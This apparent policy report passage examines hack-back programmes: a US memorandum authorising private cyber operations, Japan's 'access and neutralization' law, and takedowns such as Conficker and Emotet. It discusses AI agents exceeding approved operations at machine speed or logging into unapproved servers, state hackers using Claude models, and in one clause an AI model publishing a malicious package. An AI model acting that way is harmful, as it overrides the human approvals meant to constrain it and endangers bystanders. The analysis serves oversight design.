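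On Thursday the directors approve an effects operation to disable the control panel. Halfway through, the company learns that the rented server also handles calls for an ambulance service. It now has reason to believe that the operation may kill someone. The memorandum requires it to notify the center immediately, but this clause doesn't mention stopping the operation. The directors would surely order a halt once they heard about the ambulance service, and their procedures could make the halt automatic, but an agent might complete the operation before anyone had read the message.

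The agent has the most freedom between the approval of the surveillance operation and the first halt. The directors could limit what it does in that period by listing the permitted machines in each package and having the software block contact with any others. This would slow the company down whenever a gang moved to a new server, though spying on a gang is seldom urgent.

### The presumption that criminals are only criminals

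The program may target only groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under a government's direction. Officials are to assume a group meets this test "unless clear intelligence exists" to the contrary.

The memorandum's exclusion is much narrower than CSIS understands it to be. CSIS reads it as forbidding operations against any group associated with a state, but a gang that sometimes takes orders from an intelligence service and sometimes steals for itself would still be a permitted target. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, thinks the presumption may even signal a priority on groups that act as proxies for states.

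A practical reason for such a presumption is that officials could hardly approve anything if they had to prove that a group had no connection to any government. CSIS describes how Russian gangs overlap with the state, North Korean state hackers commit crimes to get around sanctions, and Chinese hackers moonlight for their own profit. Sorting out these ties can take months.

But the presumption makes a group a permitted target when officials lack clear intelligence about who runs it, and that is the wrong default. Suppose officials consider 100 groups, foreign governments run 20 of them, and the United States has clear intelligence about half of those 20. The program then treats 90 groups as permitted targets, and ten of them are really state hackers. If companies attack ten of the 90 at random, the chance of hitting at least one government is about 70 percent. These numbers are invented,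 and officials would not choose targets at random. The example mainly shows that the error rate depends on how much intelligence officials have when they decide.

The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer pointed out to CyberScoop that this rewards companies for knowing as little as possible, because a company that looks hard for links to a government may lose its target. Ottenheimer also imagined a gang escaping by claiming to be the state, but that seems less of a problem because the gang's own claim would probably not count as clear intelligence.

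A better rule would make the burden of proof depend on the operation. Officials could keep the presumption for quietly reading a server's files, but require positive evidence that a group is independent before anyone destroys anything. If the program becomes as public as its supporters want, the government that owns a destroyed server will know that the United States was responsible.

### The instruction to automate

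The memorandum directs the center to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", within the law and the memorandum's other requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as encouragement to automate and warns that AI agents could exceed the approved limits at machine speed.

In context, the sentence is probably about paperwork, because it is addressed to the government's center and follows a sentence about improving procedures. Software could usefully check, for example, whether two agencies are planning to enter the same server. The sentence does not override the duty to get written approval, so it does not permit automatic counterattacks.

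The program could still weaken human approval indirectly. If one piece of software writes the proposal, another summarizes it, and a director signs after reading the summary, a named person has approved it in writing but may know very little about the target. How well officials review packages, and how many they can handle, will matter as much as the requirement to sign. Robert Graham, who runs Errata Security, accepts that companies will not be hacking back as they please under the program, but he wonders whether officials will eventually tell them to stop asking and do what they think is best.

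### Who pays when something goes wrong

WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* stresses that the memorandum leaves the hacking laws unchanged. The memorandum does not grant companies immunity from federal prosecution, although Crowell & Moring describes it as purporting to do so. It requires the program to comply with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and places the companies under government control, apparently so that they fall within the exemption for law enforcement.

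That argument is reasonable. An agency can hardly do all its work without contractors, and a company acting on a federal official's written order looks very different from one that breaks into systems on its own. But the company would be relying on an interpretation that no court has tested. Before the memorandum, Cooper and colleagues advised companies not to trust informal assurances that nobody would prosecute them.

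A bystander could also sue. The act allows a civil suit if the intrusion causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year, interferes with medical care, injures someone, threatens public health or safety, or damages certain government computers. Suppose a company disables a shared server and a small online shop loses $3,000 in sales. The shop probably couldn't sue under the act. If it lost $30,000 it could, but it would recover only economic damages. It would have to sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage. It would also have to find out who disabled the server, which might be impossible if the operation was secret.

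The memorandum allows but does not require the Justice Department and Homeland Security to demand a bond of at least $1 million from each company, though the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law treats the bond as compulsory. A company would forfeit the bond for breaking its contract with the government. The memorandum does not direct the money to people the company has harmed, and a company that stayed within an approved package would keep its bond however much damage it did.

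CSIS wants Congress to give companies blanket legal protection for the first year and then decide what protection they need. This would attract more companies, but it would remove one of the few reasons they have to be careful with other people's servers. Congress could instead protect only companies that follow an approved package, and have the government compensate bystanders. Bystanders would then be paid without having to prove that anyone had been careless, and the department that approved the operation would bear the cost.

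The contracts may settle some of this between the government and the companies. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, advises companies to work out liability, indemnity and bonding before they sign. But an American contract does not bind foreign prosecutors, and breaking into a server in another country is normally a crime there even if the US government has approved it.

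Graham noticed that the memorandum doesn't explain what happens to seized assets. Under letters of marque, private captains kept a share of the ships they took, which gave them a reason to treat more ships as enemies. A company that earned a share of seized cryptocurrency would have a similar reason to classify doubtful wallets as criminal. A fixed fee would be safer, especially if the company were paid even when an investigation didn't lead to an operation.

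### How the memorandum went down

CSIS broadly supports the program but wants the government to draw up a list of permitted targets and share it with the companies, along with its intelligence. It suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That is a good first test because a mistaken seizure is easier to reverse than a wiped server. If the list names groups, officials would still have to decide which machines belong to each one.

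In *Private Sector Hackers*, the law firm Steptoe says the program could improve on today's narrow, case-by-case court approvals by giving companies a regular channel to propose operations. The firm also warns that governments that work with criminals might step up their attacks, including on the participating companies.

France is much more hostile to private hack-back and has opposed it for years. In *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, Roussey (2026) argues that the practice is unacceptable to France and that other countries shouldn't allow it either. In 2018 France launched the Paris Call, a declaration on cyber security whose supporters are asked to prevent companies from hacking back for their own purposes or for other private parties. The United States joined it in 2021.

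American officials could reply that companies in the program act for the government. That may satisfy the wording of the Paris Call, but France also objects to foreign states entering its computers without permission. If the Ohio gang had rented its server in Marseille, France would have grounds to complain to Washington and to prosecute the company's employees.

### What has appeared since

The directors had 60 days, until October 11, 2026, to write the program's procedures. No published version had surfaced by early December, and the memorandum doesn't require one. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and that payment and protection for companies were unresolved. The directors can't approve any operation until procedures exist. Their first status report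 is due around February 8, 2027, and it may stay secret too.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would set up a separate pilot program for military operations, in which contractors gain access to foreign systems from their own infrastructure under Cyber Command's direction. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026), contractors already supply hacking tools, but only military personnel may use them against an adversary. The pilot would let contractors break in and keep the access open, but not disrupt anything.

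Supporters of the pilot argue that contractors could do the slow work of gaining access to foreign networks, which can take months or years, and leave the attacks to soldiers. Some experts believe that China has ten times as many military hackers as the United States. Herbert Lin of Stanford said in Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) that Cyber Command can't penetrate every system a president might one day want to attack.

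The experts disagreed about how provocative mere access to a network is. Kurt Sanger, a former Cyber Command lawyer, compared it to a minor trespass. Lin compared it to North Korea digging a tunnel into South Korea without sending any troops through. Lin's comparison fits better when the network controls something a country needs in a war. Gary Brown, Cyber Command's first senior legal counsel, said that contractors who work from their own infrastructure could make that infrastructure a legitimate military target. A former military cyber commander warned that overseeing the contractors would take a lot of human attention.

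The pilot had apparently not become law by early December. BillTrack50 (2026) recorded that the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill on July 23, and the House and Senate still had to agree on a common text.

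## Japan's law on entering and disabling attackers' servers

Japan has written into law much of what the American program leaves to unpublished procedures. On May 16, 2025, Japan's parliament passed two acts on active cyber defense. Police and soldiers normally need approval from an independent commission before they enter an attacker's server, even if they only want to inspect it.

One act requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report attacks and lets the government collect communications data. The other amends older laws to allow entry into servers, which officials call "access and neutralization". The commission started work in April 2026. The power to enter servers took effect on October 1, a date the cabinet set by order, according to Trend Micro's *What Organizations Should Prepare for under "Active Cyber Defense"* (2026). Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber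 Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that the government can't collect communications data under the new rules until November 23, 2027. Until then, police may enter servers but have to find them by other means, such as companies' reports and tips from allies.

The prime minister appoints the chair and four members of the Cyber Communications Oversight Commission with the consent of both houses of the Diet. Entering a server requires the commission's approval, whether the server is in Japan or abroad. The police do not need a court warrant in either case. Japan therefore requires approval to enter the hijacked router in the flat near the ministry, which a rule covering only servers abroad would leave out.

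### One operation against a server abroad

Suppose a rented server in the Netherlands controls malware inside a Japanese power company. Accounts differ on what happens next, so the steps described here follow the Cabinet Secretariat's text of the amending act and the government's explanations.

A police officer must first find traffic or data that is, or that the officer suspects is, part of a cyberattack. There must also be an urgent need to prevent serious harm to people or property. The officer may then order the server's administrator to remove the malware, or remove it directly. A Dutch hosting company could probably ignore a Japanese police order, so the officer would be more likely to remove the malware directly.

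Only officers whom the head of the National Police Agency has designated for their skills may use this power, and for a foreign server they must belong to the national agency, not a prefectural force. A server counts as foreign for this purpose unless the police have good reason to think it is in Japan. Uncertainty about a server's location therefore leads to more checks, whereas under the American program's presumption about gangs, uncertainty leads to fewer. The rules for foreign servers will probably apply to most operations, since 99.4 percent of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, according to the National Cybersecurity Office's explanation of the two acts (2025).

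Any action against a foreign server requires a response policy reviewed by the National Security Council, which the prime minister chairs. Under the council's *Guideline on the Operation of Access and Neutralization Measures* (2025), one policy typically covers a campaign, meaning repeated attacks by one group on particular organizations or sectors. The National Cybersecurity Office, which answers to the minister for cyber security, then divides the work in each operation between the police and the military.

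The police must also consult the foreign minister, who checks whether international law permits the entry. The minister has no formal veto, because the statute requires only consultation. The police attach the result of the consultation to their application to the commission, which approves the operation if it meets the legal conditions.

According to the National Cybersecurity Office, a hijacked server usually still has the vulnerability that let the attackers in, and the police can use it too. Once inside, the officers list the installed programs and find the ones running the attack. They then stop or delete these programs, or change the settings to lock the attackers out. They may not needlessly disrupt anyone's legitimate business. Afterwards they must inform the server's administrator without delay, unless they can't find the administrator or doing so would make it harder to prevent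 harm. The article does not require them to inform the Dutch government.

| Check before entering a foreign server | Who makes it | If there is no time |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a response policy? | National Security Council | The guideline has no exception |
| Does international law permit the entry? | Foreign minister, whom the police consult | Still required |
| Does the operation meet the legal conditions? | Oversight commission | Police notify it afterwards |
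| Who commands the operation? | Head of the National Police Agency | Still required |

### When the military takes part

The prime minister may order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to join in if someone abroad attacks important computers in an especially organized and planned way. These include the computers of governments, critical infrastructure and some defense contractors. Three further conditions apply:

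- The attack is likely to cause damage that is hard to repair and seriously endangers the country.
- Only the military has the technology or information needed to prevent this.
- The National Public Safety Commission, which supervises the police, has requested the military's help or agreed to it.

The government's summary describes such attackers as backed by a foreign government, but the statute requires only that they be abroad and that the attack be organized and planned. These conditions are much easier to establish quickly than a state's responsibility. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* says the prime minister first designates a "specified incident", but that step isn't in the statute.

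The prime minister's order must name the attack, the computers under protection, the measures and the period. The National Security Council and the cabinet must both approve it. The soldiers then work jointly with the police and follow the same steps, under the defense minister's command. The order does not replace the commission's approval.

The military can also act without such an order to protect its own computers and, at the request of US forces, American military computers in Japan. The foreign minister and the commission have the same roles in these cases.

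### Would the exception become the ordinary route?

The emergency exception waives only the need for the commission's prior approval. Police may act without it when the server is already sending traffic that seriously disrupts an important computer or threatens to, or when some other special reason leaves no time to ask for it. They must then promptly notify the commission, which checks whether they acted properly and can recommend corrective steps to the police leadership.

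This exception could easily grow. The first condition describes almost any live attack meant to knock out an important system. The ordinary route also requires an urgent need, so the two routes differ only in how urgent the need is. An official who believes that every attack by AI agents is too fast to wait for the commission could use the exception nearly every time. In an explainer on active cyber defense, the Japanese engineer who blogs as Jxck (2026) writes that the police have a lot of discretion.

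Even when police skip the commission, the foreign minister must still be consulted, and a new campaign still needs a response policy from the National Security Council, so the exception doesn't let police answer an attack within seconds. For a known campaign, the council may have set the policy weeks earlier, and police could have asked for the commission's approval then too.

Preparation also takes time. Ichida cites a 2017 article by James McGhee, who found that preparing an American cyber operation from scratch could take unrealistically long. A team that needs two days to study a server can consult a five-member commission during that time.

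The government may also learn of an attack late. In November 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for infrastructure companies' reports to reach the National Cybersecurity Office within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest, according to her office's record of that month's ministerial meeting on cybersecurity (2026). Waiting for the commission would therefore often not be the longest delay.

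The exception is therefore most likely to become routine for floods of traffic and destructive malware that is already running. It is harder to justify for botnet removals, which can usually wait a day, or for theft, which may not disrupt the victim's computer. The commission could keep members on call at night, so that "no time" applies only when a response cannot wait minutes, rather than whenever it cannot wait hours for the office to open.

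Lawmakers added a requirement that the commission report to the Diet how many operations it approved and how many the police told it about only afterwards. If it reported 30 approvals and 10 notices, a quarter of the operations would have used the exception to prior approval. These totals could mislead, because one approval might cover hundreds of identical routers and one notice only a single server.

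### Could software choose the action?

The article on entering servers doesn't mention software that acts on its own. It gives that power to a designated officer with the necessary knowledge and ability. The act on communications data, by contrast, explicitly requires automation. Software must select the data relevant to an attack without anyone reading the messages, and delete the rest immediately. This protects privacy because officials never see most of what they collect. Lawmakers evidently knew how to provide for automation, but the fact that they did not mention it in the other act doesn't amount to a ban.

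A script that deletes one known program when an officer starts it is the officer's tool. An AI agent that decides whether to stop a program, delete it or change the server's passwords is a harder case. The statute limits the officer to measures "normally necessary" to prevent harm, and the agent would have to judge what is necessary on a server it has just entered. The officer would remain responsible for a choice that neither the officer nor the commission had seen beforehand.

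As in the American program, the range of choices the software could make depends on how specific the approval is. The article doesn't list what an approval must specify, although the prime minister's order to the military must specify the measures. The commission could close this gap by asking every applicant which actions it wants to take and whether software will choose between them.

Such limits may be hard to write in advance. The National Police Agency's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the agency couldn't fully assess its new power to give orders to administrators, because the recipients and content would vary too much from one attack to another. Administrators can object if an order makes no sense, but an agent deleting files gets no such warning.

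The law is stricter about a second server. Connecting to a computer to examine how it operates normally needs approval, so an agent that found passwords for another machine could not log in to check whether that machine also belonged to the attackers, unless the approval already covered it.

Japan will be tempted to automate because it is short of cyber specialists for national security work. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* puts the shortage in the tens of thousands.

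### Secrecy, force and sovereignty

Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications and renounces the use of force to settle international disputes. In slides for a meeting of citizens and lawmakers, the lawyer Kaido (2025) called the bill a plan for constant internet surveillance and a cyber version of a first strike.

On secrecy, the government replies that it will analyze only technical data such as addresses and commands, not the text or subject lines of emails. The scheme excludes messages between people in Japan. The commission must approve in advance any collection without consent, and must inspect how officials handle the data. The lower house added a clause that limits the use of these powers to the necessary minimum. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's author, who testified on the bill as an expert, found no compelling reason to expect a breach of the constitution.

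*Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, gives a less confident assessment. It warns that AI is making it easier to identify people from technical data, and says the commission's independence is unclear. The appointment rules offer some protection, but a government with a majority in both houses can choose all five members.

The government treats entering a server as police work rather than a use of force. Even soldiers act under provisions borrowed from the police law, and the scheme addresses attacks that fall short of an armed attack. Jxck compares the power to that of an officer who enters a house without permission after hearing screams. The comparison fits deleting malware, at least inside Japan. It would be a poor fit for a counterattack that floods a server with junk traffic, which *New Legislation Signals Japan's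 Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* gives as an example of what the law permits. The government's examples are milder. A flood could also knock the hosting company's other customers offline, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on needlessly disrupting legitimate business.

Kaido also doubts that the police will follow the law, citing their wrongful case against the machinery maker Ohkawara Kakohki. This doubt is an argument for outside approval before an operation, because a recommendation made afterward comes too late to protect the server's owner.

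Foreign governments may object on grounds of sovereignty. Japan's government says it will stay within international law, relying on necessity and similar justifications where it has to. Yamaguchi (2025), in a paper on active cyber defense and international law for the defense ministry's research institute, thinks such justifications are available but recommends that the government plan graduated responses to different kinds of attack, test its tools to keep their effects within bounds, and publish enough to defend its actions abroad. The last recommendation may be the hardest to follow because, as Jxck notes, the police don't announce their operations.

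### What has happened since October 2026

Within weeks of the new power taking effect, hackers broke into dozens of companies and government agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). One victim, the internet company GMO, publicly asked the state to use active cyber defense. Okada (2026) reports in ITmedia that GMO's own security experts had pointed out the weakness beforehand, and that people on social media accused the company of shifting the blame.

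The law has no procedure for such a request, which Jxck compares to a burglary victim telling the police to set up roadblocks. A company can report the attack and supply evidence, but the police decide what to do. The American program is almost the opposite, because companies propose the operations.

At a meeting on October 26, Takaichi said that once the government had established the facts of an attack, it would choose strategically among all its options, including access and neutralization, according to the record from the prime minister's office (2026). Outsiders may not learn whether the police have used the power until the commission reports to the Diet.

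The next day Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said the scheme might already be out of date and called for an "Active Cyber Defense 2.0". He worried that defenders could fall behind because attackers use AI without restrictions (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

The cabinet released about 10 billion yen on November 6 for an emergency package that covers basic security with the help of AI, better intelligence and investigation, strategic responses to attacks, and support for victims. Takaichi also ordered ministers to study revising the law so that the government could gather more information about attacks.

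Three days later, *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026) reported that the government and the ruling bloc were considering monitoring communications within Japan. Supporters argue that cross-border traffic alone doesn't reveal enough to prevent attacks. This is a reasonable argument, since traffic from a router like the one in the flat near the ministry is domestic. But excluding domestic messages was one of the government's main answers to concerns about the secrecy of communications, and the government may drop that exclusion before it starts collecting foreign traffic.

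In *Japan's Cyber-Intelligence Overhaul is an Opportunity to Champion the Rule of Law*, Sugiyama (2026) sees the changes as a chance for Japan to show its commitment to the rule of law at home and abroad. The revision Takaichi ordered concerns what the government may observe and does not change the approval needed to enter a server.

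## Asking the network's owner to act

A Dutch hosting company could probably ignore an order from the Japanese police, but it might well act on a request. Attackers rent or hijack most of the systems they use, so the company that runs a system can often cut them off. This isn't an external response, because the company is acting on its own equipment, so the strict rule lets a defender's software send the request without human approval.

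The request can go directly to the company or through a computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles incidents for a country or organization and works with its counterparts abroad. Many CERTs can't switch anything off themselves, but they know whom to contact.

### What an owner can switch off

| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a server | Hosting company | Orders sent from that server | Infected computers, and the attacker's freedom to rent another server |
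| Redirect a domain name | Registry or registrar | Malware that looks up that name | Malware that uses numerical addresses or has no central server |
| Filter traffic | Internet provider | Connections to the server through that provider | Connections through other providers |
| Revoke an account | Cloud, email or AI company | Everything the attacker does through the account | Other accounts, including ones opened under false names |

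Malware often finds its command server by domain name, because the hackers can then change servers without changing the malware. The registry that manages names with a given ending, such as .com, can point the name at a sinkhole, a harmless machine run by researchers or police. The sinkhole records which computers connect, so someone can warn their owners. Unlike the replacement servers in the Coreflood case, a sinkhole that only records connections changes nothing on the infected computers.

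Herpig counts a government order to block or reroute traffic as active cyber defense. An order leaves the provider less choice than a request, but the provider still makes the change on its own equipment.

### Conficker: 50,000 names a day

The Conficker worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows in November 2008. On the first evening, infected computers were probing one research institute's network about 3,000 times an hour. Fifteen hours later the figure was 115,000.

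Each computer infected with the Conficker worm generated the same list of 250 domain names a day and tried them all for new instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one, so defenders had to block all 250. At first a small company, Support Intelligence, registered hundreds of names a day at its own expense. In February 2009 Microsoft, several registries, security researchers and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, formed what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN waived its fees, and the group pointed the names at sinkholes, which are servers run by defenders.

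The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across 110 domain endings, most of them run by individual countries. Piscitello (2010) reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* that some registries refused to block names without a court order, and that some of the contact details ICANN relied on were wrong. Because the list of names changed daily, a court order that took even a day could come too late.

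The longer list also had a drawback for the author. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so if the author obtained one, only about 1 percent of the infected computers would find it that day. With the earlier versions, the author could reach every infected computer that was online through a single name the group had missed. The group missed two names in March 2009 through human error, and more computers upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million upgraded in all.

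The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, judges the blocking largely successful. It relies on interviews with 15 members of the group, who had an interest in that conclusion. The worm's author may also have held back for other reasons, such as the publicity. The worm's new version let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, and in April it installed a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software.

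The group also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake, because the worm sometimes generated a domain name that somebody already owned. It restored them promptly. By its own account, the group's main failure was not cleaning the infected computers. About seven million were still infected in October 2009. The group couldn't use its sinkholes to clean them, because the worm accepted only code signed with its author's key.

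### Emotet: blocking what police couldn't seize

Emotet was a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. Police from several countries planned to take over its command servers together, but they couldn't reach all of them. Some were in countries where Emotet's activities were illegal only if the victims included that country's citizens.

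Team Cymru's *Taking Down Emotet* describes how the company, which tracks malicious infrastructure, asked large network operators to block the servers that police had not seized. Each copy of the Emotet malware carried a list of up to 100 servers and tried them until one answered. Suppose police had seized 60 servers on a list of 100. An infected computer could still have reached the criminals through the other 40, but if networks blocked those, it would have kept trying until it reached a server the police controlled.

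Only one operator declined Team Cymru's invitation, because it would not act without legal papers. Another wanted to help but had frozen all unnecessary changes during the COVID-19 lockdowns. On January 26, 2021, the number of working criminal servers that Team Cymru could see fell from over 100 to zero.

The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies and authorities in over 50 countries about servers hijacked by the Emotet malware. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reported that, after the disruption, police sent information about victims to computer emergency response teams (CERTs) around the world. Spamhaus, a nonprofit that tracks spam and malware, received a list of about 1.3 million stolen email accounts and contacted the roughly 3,000 networks responsible for them.

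The police also used Emotet's own update system to cut infected computers off from the criminals, which went further than asking owners to act. Even so, Emotet returned in November 2021.

### Microsoft in Ukraine

On February 23, 2022, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft detected malware built to erase computers at 19 Ukrainian government bodies and infrastructure operators. According to Microsoft's *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine*, the company updated Defender, its security software, to recognize the malware within three hours. Computers running Defender could then block the malware without anyone entering a Russian server.

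Microsoft went further with a setting that stops unfamiliar programs from changing protected files. Normally each organization's own staff would turn it on, which was difficult and sometimes dangerous during the invasion. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) explains that the Ukrainian government used special legal measures to let the company turn it on remotely across the country. The state gave that permission, so not every owner had necessarily consented. The setting is easy to reverse, but it could stop a hospital's old software from saving records.

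In the war's first four months, Microsoft saw destructive attacks on 48 Ukrainian organizations. It says that defenses withstood attacks far more often than they failed. Microsoft sells Defender and the cloud services it credits for this, and it doesn't say how many attacks would have succeeded without them.

On April 6, 2022, Microsoft also obtained a US court order to take control of seven domains used in attacks by Strontium, its name at the time for Russia's Unit 26165, and redirected them to a sinkhole. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberattacks targeting Ukraine* (2022), it had already used the same legal process 15 times to seize more than 100 domains. Having an established process makes each court decision faster, but the unit evidently kept obtaining new domains.

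### Taking away an attacker's AI

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts as it found them and notified victims.

An AI company can stop attacks on many victims at once by revoking the hackers' accounts, without touching a server in any of the victims' countries. Its records may also show what the hackers asked its model to do, which a hosting company rarely sees. But hackers can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where there is no account to revoke.

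Companies still have to work together across many networks to counter a botnet. Reuters' *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (2026) reported that the United States, Germany and Canada acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices. The botnets flooded websites, including some belonging to the US Defense Department, with junk traffic. The US Department of Justice thanked Akamai, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Google and Lumen, among other companies.

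### Days against minutes

Most published takedown times are far longer than the attacks. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection, or 23 days if their names closely resembled a legitimate site's. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) put the average life of servers for the hacking tool Cobalt Strike at 11.2 days and the median at 5. Hackers abandon some servers by choice, so the Censys figures don't show how quickly hosting companies respond.

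Other estimates are shorter. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of malicious domain registrations, notes that phishing attacks typically end within a day of appearing on a blocklist. Part of the difference could be that a hosting company may remove a page well before a registrar deletes the domain name. DNSRF, a domain abuse research group, found that mitigation took a few days on average, while phishing and malware often do their harm in the first 24 hours.

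Intruders often spread to a second computer within half an hour, long before most hosting companies or registrars act on a request. The request is therefore more likely to protect the attacker's next targets than to stop the break-in that prompted it.

Owners can act much faster when they find the problem on their own systems, because they don't have to persuade another company. Microsoft took three hours to act in Ukraine, and the software repository where Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package removed it in about an hour.

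Agreements with a few large registrars could save time in dealing with attack domains. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found that ten registrars handled 59.2 percent of the attack domains whose registrar was known. But another 4,464 registrars handled the rest, and attackers could move to those that are slower to act.

Speed matters less if the attackers soon return. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites a study of internet providers that hosted spamming, in which most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined police seizures of websites that rent out floods of junk traffic. Many operators tried to return promptly, and they put new sites online faster after a second round of seizures than after the first.

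### When asking doesn't work

Some hosting companies make a business of ignoring complaints. In late 2025 the authorities took down one of the larger ones, CrazyRDP, whose equipment was in the Netherlands. Spamhaus found that as some legitimate networks cracked down, abuse became more concentrated on those that didn't. Other networks can block the worst of these networks entirely, though this also cuts off any honest customers they have.

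Hostile governments are a harder problem. In the second half of 2024, more than 60 percent of the active botnet command servers Spamhaus (2025) listed were on Chinese networks. Foreigners can rent or hijack servers there, so China's government did not necessarily run them. China also helped fight the Conficker worm by agreeing fairly quickly to block its .cn domain names. But a government is unlikely to shut down a server that its own intelligence service is using, and a detailed request would reveal to that service what the victim knows.

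A request can also warn criminals. Team Cymru notes that some hosting companies may have ties to criminals, and that serving legal papers in advance can give the criminals time to escape. The group fighting the Conficker worm had about 300 people on its mailing list by late March 2009, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. Police and network operators reduced this risk with Emotet by acting at the same time, but that requires weeks of planning, during which victims remain exposed.

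Shutting down a server can also destroy evidence. Anything held only in its memory disappears when it loses power, and the operators of the junk-traffic websites erased their logs before coming back. A hosting company should copy a server's disk and memory before suspending it, if the law allows, or disconnect it and leave it running.

### The UN norms and the trust between CERTs

In 2015, experts from 20 governments agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states in cyberspace, and the UN General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to reduce malicious activity from their own territory against another country's critical infrastructure.

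The norm would cover the hospitals in state A, whose attackers send commands from a hijacked university server in state C. It covers the theft of a foreign ministry's documents less clearly, because governments differ on what counts as critical infrastructure. It also doesn't set a deadline.

Since May 2024 the UN has run a directory in which countries can name diplomatic and technical contacts for serious incidents, and more than 100 have done so. The UN periodically checks that the contacts respond, which should prevent some of the problems ICANN had with Conficker. Joining is voluntary, and a technical contact may have no power over a private hosting company.

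Under another of the 2015 norms, states should not harm another country's authorized CERTs or use their own for malicious international activity. The two duties are linked, because a CERT that takes part in attacks has little reason to expect other countries to leave it alone.

Suppose A's CERT sends the university's address to C's CERT, which replies with traffic records that reveal two more hijacked servers. If A's military uses those records to break into all three, C's CERT will probably share less next time. A would then lose help with ordinary incidents too. Team Cymru (2026) says such cooperation depends on trust that people build before a crisis, often outside formal contracts.

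Automatic threats would do similar damage. If every message from A meant that A's software would enter the server unless C acted within an hour, C's CERT would be receiving ultimatums. A's CERT should only ask for help and pass on evidence. Officials who want to use a foreign CERT's data to plan an external response should ask that CERT first, even though it may refuse.

### Letting providers act before anyone asks

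Baldoni would let companies take narrow, reversible steps against AI agents they host, provided governments define in advance when a company may step in. Baldoni also wants the United States and its European allies to have compatible procedures for immediate containment.

The same approach could work for hijacked servers. The network operator that declined to help against Emotet wanted legal papers because a company that is compelled to act isn't liable. A law that listed permitted steps could give operators that protection before an attack. Companies may prefer this to having others enter their servers. Bogaciov says the members of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, oppose private hack-back and favor collective defense and international cooperation.

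Even a reversible suspension can do lasting harm, so the permission should limit how long a suspension can run and exclude some servers, such as those that hold hospitals' drug records.

Requests to the network's owner can also bypass human approval. If A's software sends a request and the hosting company's software carries it out automatically, a server in C can go offline without any person deciding that it should. The strict rule permits this because the company is acting on its own system. It would be safer for the suspension to expire after an hour unless someone at the company reviews the evidence and renews it.

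### Keeping forged requests out

Attackers would have good reason to abuse such a channel, because a single false message could take a rival's shop or a hospital offline. Hackers have already abused requests for data in a similar way. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer information to hackers who posed as police officers, and that some of the forged requests came from hacked police email accounts.

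| What the attacker might do | What the channel would need |
|---|---|
| Pose as a national CERT | A digital signature that the provider checks against a trusted list of keys |
| Steal a CERT's signing key | A second approval from a separate device, and a quick way to cancel the key |
| Resend a genuine request months later | A unique number and an expiry time on every request |
| Send thousands of requests at once | A limit for each sender, above which a person has to look |
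| Trick an honest CERT into naming an innocent server | A check by the provider of its own records |

The last trick is the hardest to stop because the report would carry a real signature. Team Cymru reports that botnet operators commonly plant false server details in their malware to mislead researchers. An attacker could plant a hospital's address in malware and wait for a CERT's software to report it. Team Cymru guards against this by connecting to suspected servers from several places and checking whether they answer the way the malware's real servers do.

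The UN directory could help providers identify the CERT that represents a country, but it wasn't built to authenticate automatic takedown requests. Someone would also have to decide which governments' keys to accept. If a provider accepted keys from every government, it could silence dissidents whom a government called hackers. If it accepted keys only from allied governments, it would ignore genuine requests from much of the world. A provider could accept keys from many governments but act automatically only when its own records confirm the attack, and leave the other requests to its staff.

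## Weapons rules that leave out cyberspace

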